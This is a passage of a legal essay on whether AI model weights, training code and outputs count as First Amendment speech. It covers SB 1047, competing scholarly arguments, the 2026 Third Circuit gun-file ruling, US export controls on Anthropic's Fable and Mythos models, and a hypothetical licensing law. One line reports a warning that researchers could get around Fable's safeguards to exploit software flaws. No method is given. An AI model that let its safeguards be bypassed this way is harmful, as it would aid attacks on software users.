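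He allowed two exceptions. First, a ban on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unprotected. But he noted that most users reach models through the cloud and don't need the weights. Second, the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, though the government could still win under the test from the draft-card case.

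The padlock argument is hard to answer if the only idea that weights convey is how the model itself works. Rozenshtein's description of how people use weights is less convincing. He wrote in one place that they function "solely" as instructions and in another that they do so "primarily", and only "primarily" is right. Researchers also exchange weights to study them, and the CDT and Mozilla letter pointed out that auditors can test a model more thoroughly when they can see inside it. Cloud access is a poor substitute for those users.

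### SB 1047

The argument soon moved to California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state senate passed in May 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as help with building biological weapons. Developers that could not certify this would have had to take precautions against misuse. Since nobody can enforce precautions on a model that strangers have downloaded, the bill would in practice have stopped some open-weight releases.

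Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, defended the bill's constitutionality, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. Their main point about weights was that no human writes them or can read them. A machine-learning process sets the numbers, and a team of leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. They argued that weights therefore fail a test the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct, which requires that someone meant to convey a particular message and that viewers were likely to understand it.

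The lack of human readers is the stronger half of that argument against treating weights as speech. The fact that a machine sets the values matters less. A camera sets every pixel of a digital photograph, yet the photograph is speech because somebody chose the picture and other people can see it. The test is also less strict than it sounds, because the Supreme Court said in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) that the First Amendment protects works without any message that could be put into words, such as Jackson Pollock's paintings.

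Salib and colleagues also argued that even if weights are partly expressive, SB 1047 would restrict them for their dangerous capabilities, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny, and that preventing mass casualties is obviously a substantial interest. They compared the bill to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They also gave examples of rules that might fail, such as a policy of rejecting every developer's safety certificate unread, or safety standards deliberately set too high to meet. No court ruled on these arguments, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

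### Paradis's case for strict scrutiny

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, made the fullest argument on the other side. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) complained that both camps used the word "code" for an AI system's algorithms, which tell the computer what to do, and also for its weights, which are the data the algorithms work on. He accepted that courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on instructions, including programs that defeat copyright protection, but he denied that this reasoning covers a language model's weights.

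Those weights, he argued, encode a body of human speech that people have selected, often with great care. Copyright law protects a compilation because of the compiler's choices, even if other people wrote every item in it. A few weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had said that a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when a social media company uses algorithms to assemble it. Paradis saw no principled reason to treat the curation of training data differently. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, and Chinese developers remove politically sensitive material from their training data for that reason.

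Paradis then addressed the objection that nobody can read weights. He argued that people can't read the marks on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, that digital images mean nothing until software decodes them, and that the First Amendment fully protects instrumental music even though it has no literal meaning. He limited his argument to language models, leaving models of protein folding or the game of Go with whatever protection scientific data receives. He also said that AI could still be regulated under strict scrutiny, since laws such as those on libel and trade secrets would still apply and some national security laws have survived that test.

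Paradis is right that a file does not lose protection because software has to decode it. But a music file decodes into the song the band recorded, while a language model produces different text for every prompt, including statements that contradict each other and that nobody at the company has considered. The comparison with a compilation is weak for a similar reason, because a reader can find the poems in an anthology, but most of a model's training text cannot be recovered from its weights. Paradis conceded that language models differ from ordinary compression in these ways, but answered that existing doctrine gives no reason why the difference should matter. That is fair, although courts have had few opportunities to give such a reason.

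Paradis's step from "speech" to "strict scrutiny" is the weakest part of his argument. Content-neutral laws receive intermediate scrutiny even if they regulate something that is undoubtedly speech. In *Turner Broadcasting*, the Supreme Court accepted that cable companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose channels, but still applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that made them carry local stations. As Paradis noted, the *NetChoice* majority did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied there. He would need to show that a law on weights is content-based. A rule about political slant in training data clearly would be, but a rule about the amount of computing power used in training probably would not.

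A better argument for his conclusion is that a language model's main function is to produce language. Huang's code decrypted video, so a judge could describe what it did without mentioning any idea. But a law against models that can explain how to make a pathogen depends on the subject of the explanation, which looks more like a content-based rule than anything in *Green*. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where a ban on supporting terrorist groups covered teaching and advice. The Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because liability depended on what the plaintiffs said, but it still upheld the law. The argument is weaker for a model that breaks into computers by itself, because the danger comes from what the model does to a machine, as it did with Huang's recorder.

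Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, acknowledged a version of this difficulty but sided with Rozenshtein. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the two were looking for restrictions that would survive in court. They concluded that the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms but not weights. Engineers write those algorithms in readable languages, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses, whereas nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. Paradis ranked the two almost the opposite way, giving weights stronger protection than algorithms. Mark and Scher also treated weights as similar to object code, and said the Ninth Circuit had found in *Bernstein* that object code is not protected expression, though Fletcher expressed no opinion on that question.

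### Whether anyone can read weights

The claim that weights are unreadable depends partly on the state of research, so it could go out of date. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how one of the company's Claude models handled particular prompts. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas leading to one of Austin. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Six months later Mark and Scher still wrote that the field largely does not understand how models work inside, though their source was a social media post by the head of a Google DeepMind interpretability team.

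Work like this shows that weights are not completely opaque, but it supports the free-speech argument less than it may seem to. The Anthropic researchers ran the model and built a simpler network to stand in for parts of it, rather than reading the weights as a programmer reads source code. Rozenshtein had already accepted that people could learn about a model through computational analysis. Kerr's padlock is also relevant, because someone who takes a lock apart learns how it works without receiving a message from the locksmith.

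Interpretability could matter more if it changed how people use weights. Suppose a researcher trains a small model to demonstrate a hidden flaw and publishes its weights so that colleagues can check the finding. The weights would be part of a scientific exchange, much as Snuffle was. That would support a claim that her publication is protected, but not a general right to distribute weights.

### Outputs are a separate question

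A court could rule that the text a model produces is speech without ruling on the weights. Salib and colleagues argued that such text is generally nobody's speech, because developers build models to produce statements that neither they nor the users have thought of. For example, ChatGPT might write that Paul was the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. Mark and Scher thought that courts would probably protect text people create with a model as human speech made with a tool, and that listeners' rights also favoured protection.

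In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued a company that runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights. Nobody in the case was trying to publish a model, so the ruling offers little support to either side of the dispute over weights. Paradis's theory relies on how people select the training data, so it could hold even if outputs are not speech.

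### The gun-file ruling of 2026

The most important recent appeals decision on code concerns 3D-printed guns, not AI. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute to anyone in the state, except licensed manufacturers, files that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

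The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. The person claiming protection must show that the law burdens an expressive use. She adopted Kerr's argument, including the bank robbery example, and rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use.

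Judges must now look at several facts about the code in question:

- its technical form, such as source code or object code;
- how people use it in practice;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- its purpose;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not apply these factors to the gun files. The plaintiffs had described the files so vaguely that she could not tell what they contained or which of them the law prohibited, and they had turned down a chance to amend their complaint. She therefore did not decide which level of scrutiny applied. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, because it confirmed that code can qualify.

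The ruling adds an obstacle for model publishers, though. In *Junger* and *Corley*, the judges accepted that code was speech before considering its function, so the government had to justify its rules. In the Third Circuit, a publisher can lose before the government has to justify anything under the First Amendment. Paradis's argument from data would also be harder to make there. The gun-file plaintiffs had called their files "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, and Krause replied that information is not automatically speech. She pointed to aeronautical charts, which are full of data but have been treated by courts as products, like a compass.

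Other parts of her opinion are more useful to publishers. She read *Corley* as protecting both source code and object code when one programmer sends it to another, so it is risky to assume that weights are unprotected because they resemble object code. Her questions about purpose and audience would also favour a researcher who publishes a small model to prove a point, but a company that releases a general-purpose model for millions of people to run would find them harder to answer.

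In August 2026, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argued that the Third Circuit's decision directly conflicted with *Junger*, and reported that a federal trial court in Florida had already adopted the Third Circuit's list of factors. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that New Jersey had declined to respond to the petition until the Court ordered it to file a response by 26 October. A single justice can prompt such an order, so it does not mean that the Court will hear the case. The case also involves a long dispute over whether it belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

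The petition cites *Green* as part of a supposed consensus among appeals courts that the First Amendment covers code. Blackman and Flores admitted that the government had conceded the point in that case, so the D.C. Circuit's decision is weak support for their claim. The main participants in the debate over weights relied on other cases. Rozenshtein discussed *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley*, and Mark and Scher drew on the same three cases. Salib and colleagues named only *Bernstein*, and Paradis described the rule for circumvention programs without naming a case. Krause did not cite *Green* either. The idea that government may regulate code for its function entered this debate mainly through *Corley*.

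No appeals court has ruled on whether model weights themselves are protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers their status unclear but recommends that any scheme for licensing them include First Amendment protections.

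## Government controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026, tested against Green

The US government twice used export law to control AI models. Neither control stopped anyone from publishing weights or led to a court ruling on the First Amendment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, wrote the rule to control exports of advanced chips and of some closed-weight models, whose weights are kept private. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly double the figure for the most advanced models of the time. Companies based in the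 United States and 18 friendly places could receive these weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to anyone else.

The rule did not apply to open-weight models. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that it did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of their weights. A related exemption suggests a practical reason. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, presumably because a licence can't keep a capability from rivals who can download an equally capable model. The threshold for closed models would therefore have risen as open models improved. Export regulations already had an exception for published software.

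Under the exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could avoid the requirement by publishing them worldwide. That makes little sense as a security policy, but it meant BIS did not have to license publication, which the government had tried to do with Bernstein.

The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, decided that this non-enforcement policy was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an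 interim rule mainly about chips and data centres.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

The next control applied to models that their developer ran on its own servers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fable was essentially Mythos with safeguards added for public use, and another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around those safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software flaws.

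Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (The Next Web, 2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person.

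The more basic difficulty was that Anthropic had not sent its models to anyone. A user types a prompt, and Anthropic's servers send back an answer. US law treats "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. That is why Rozenshtein, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the letter. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS didn't already have it.

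Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (June 2026) also doubts that access counts as a release. The essay considers a likely objection: if a rival can copy Fable's abilities by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a method called distillation, then giving access might amount to handing over the technology. It responds that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

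The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exception for widely disseminated software. This argument is in tension with the essay's main one, because if Fable's users never received the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic had disseminated it. An open-weight developer would have a much stronger claim to the exception, because anyone can download the whole model.

Rozenshtein proposed a way around the release problem. Anthropic releases its models' answers to users, and an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. The letter did not rely on this theory, since it named whole models and no such items. The theory would also have weakened the government's First Amendment position. Tatel upheld Section 1201 because Congress was indifferent to what a reader might learn from Huang's code, whereas controlling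 an answer because of the information in it regulates content.

The dispute ended before any judge considered these points. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the Washington trial court where Green and Huang began their case. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane.

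Legion had argued, among other things, that Fable counted as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from presidential sanctions. That exemption is in the sanctions statute, not in the export law that Lutnick used, but it could matter more in future. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that distil American models, and the administration considered restricting open-weight models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised and much of the AI industry signed, opposing such restrictions.

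### The search for a test case

If Legion had continued, the trial judge would have had to follow *Green*. Tatel's opinion would have helped the government argue that the order was content-neutral, because officials were worried about a model that could attack computers, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Legion's best reply would have been that the order also cut off everything else the model did, including answering questions and drafting text.

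*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, offers a theory that would suit such a customer. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, so the First Amendment protects a model's outputs even if no human wrote them. A user could make that claim without showing that weights are speech. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design safeguards, but that claim better suits a company like Anthropic, which chose not to sue.

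In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, called the First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. He asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies would have standing to sue. He wanted lawyers to get beyond "'code is speech' copium", meaning a comforting slogan, and thought the fact that the technology is a language model should count for a lot. Mowshowitz agreed that code is technically speech but pointed out that the government regulates many kinds of speech.

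The history of *Green* supports Ball's emphasis on facts. The government conceded that code can be speech, but neither Green's book nor Huang's recorder made a good test case. A stronger plaintiff against an order like Lutnick's might be a historian who was using the model to translate and interpret letters when the government cut off access. Legion could show that it had lost a business tool, but a judge would more readily see the historian's loss as a burden on speech.

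As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to government controls on model weights or model access. The closest decision that year concerned AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. On 4 March, a federal judge denied a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the law, and xAI appealed. Lawfare reported that the judge nonetheless saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

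### A worked example: a licence to publish dangerous weights

The law in this example is invented, and the analysis is original. Suppose Congress creates a federal office to test language models. If the office finds that a model can give working help with a biological weapon, the law forbids anyone to publish the model's weights without a licence from the office. The office tests a model by asking people without laboratory training to attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with the model's help and some without it. A university group wants to publish the weights of a model that the office has found dangerous. Assume the weights count as speech.

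The government would begin with Tatel's ruling on Huang. The office has to study a model to learn what it can do, just as someone enforcing Section 1201 has to read a program. But the requirement applies regardless of the views in the model's output, whether it writes socialist pamphlets or conservative ones.

The university group would answer that its model, unlike Huang's recorder, is dangerous only if somebody understands its advice and follows it. If Congress required a licence to publish any encyclopaedia containing working instructions for a weapon, the law would plainly be content-based, even if officials ignored the rest of the book. Pillard's opinion in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* gives the group some support. She wrote that strict scrutiny applies to laws whose application depends on the message conveyed, and she cited *Humanitarian Law Project*, the case about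 advice to terrorist groups.

Unlike an encyclopaedia, which contains its instructions, a model generates them when someone asks. This difference is a reason to doubt that weights are speech, but in this example they are assumed to be. The difference also does not change why the government fears this model. The group therefore has the better argument. The government's argument would be stronger if the danger came from the model operating laboratory equipment by itself.

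A court that disagreed would apply intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, but it must also be unrelated to suppressing expression, so the university group could make the same argument again. If that argument failed, the result would depend on evidence, as it did for Huang. The group could dispute the office's tests, or show that an equally capable model was already available to download from abroad, in which case the licence would prevent very little.

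The government could say that punishing misuse afterwards is no substitute for a licence, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could also say that the group had other ways to share its work, as Pillard said of film-makers who could not unlock a clip. The group could write a paper, let people use the model on a university server, or publish a version trained without the dangerous material. But none of those would let an independent researcher examine the original weights. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to show that less restrictive measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would not achieve its aim.

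An overbreadth claim would avoid one obstacle that defeated Green and Huang. If weights are speech, a law against publishing them regulates speech directly, so the government could not count non-expressive acts, such as Pillard's alarm clock repairs, in its favour. The group would still have to show a lopsided ratio of unconstitutional to constitutional applications. If the office had flagged 50 models, the claim would be strong if 45 of them gave a novice no more help than a good library. It would fail if nearly all 50 were dangerous.

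The licensing scheme would be the most vulnerable part of the law. A licence to publish something that counts as speech has, almost by definition, the close nexus to expression that Pillard found missing from the Librarian's exemptions, so the group could challenge the scheme as written, without waiting for officials to abuse it.

The court would then have to decide which safeguards the scheme needed, which depends on the earlier argument over content and function. If the office is judging content, the strict *Freedman* procedures apply; otherwise, clear standards and effective court review are enough. A published test with a fixed pass mark would probably meet the milder requirement, but a power to refuse any release that officials thought harmful to national security probably would not, because it resembles the open-ended discretion in *Bernstein*.

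Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme is sensible, because Congress could not know in advance which rule the courts would choose. But with those protections, proving that a model helps with weapons might require the government to show a judge evidence it would rather keep secret. *Freedman*'s deadline should be less of a problem, since the voluntary reviews in Trump's order were to take no more than 30 days.

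### Where the comparison with Green strains

Tatel's reasoning about function would help the government defend a law that applies based on what a model can do. Much of the rest of *Green* depends on features of Section 1201 that the hypothetical law lacks. Congress banned tools for breaking digital locks outright and left courts to decide afterwards whether someone had violated the ban. Nobody could ask the Librarian for permission to publish such a tool, so the D.C. Circuit never considered a law that lets an official decide who may publish.

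*Bernstein* did involve such a scheme, so it is a much closer match, but the opinion was withdrawn and courts don't have to follow it. Even if they did, it would not rule out every licence requirement for weights. Congress could fix the problems Fletcher found with officials' discretion and the licensing procedure, and her opinion dealt with source code that cryptographers read.

*Green* was also about access to other people's work. Pillard began her analysis with the Supreme Court's remark in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) that the First Amendment "bears less heavily when speakers assert the right to make other people's speeches". The university group, by contrast, wants to publish a model it built itself. The government might reply that the group trained the model on other people's writing, but the invented law isn't meant to protect those writers.

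### A paper, training code and weights

The government's concession about Green's book is a useful starting point for comparing kinds of publication. Suppose the university group wants to publish a paper about its research, its training code, and the weights. The hypothetical law covers only the weights, but Congress might be tempted to extend it to all three.

| Publication | What a reader still needs before the model works | Likely fate of a licence requirement |
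|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Working code, training data and a great deal of computing power | Almost certainly unconstitutional |
| Training code | Training data and a great deal of computing power | Hard to defend |
| Weights | Suitable computers and ordinary software | The government's best case |

The paper is most like Green's book. Requiring official permission for scholarship is a classic prior restraint, and the government would need a much more specific justification than a general fear of misuse. A paper that printed the model's instructions for making a weapon would be a harder case, because the text itself would be dangerous.

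The training code falls in between. Code that people can read is speech under *Junger* and *Corley*, and this code can't produce a dangerous model until someone supplies the data and pays for the computing. The government would have a stronger case if the group also published the data and training became cheap.

The concession helps less with the weights, which work without the assembly that the code in Green's book would have needed. But the government made it because the anti-trafficking provision's tests of design, marketing and commercial use did not cover the book, and that reasoning could help many model developers. If Congress wrote the same tests into a law on biological weapons, the law would cover almost no general-purpose language models, since their developers do not build or advertise them for making weapons and most customers use them for something else. A law based on capability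 alone would cover many more models. It would also burden many more lawful uses than the ban on Huang's recorder did, which would give a court a reason to examine it more closely than Tatel examined Section 1201.
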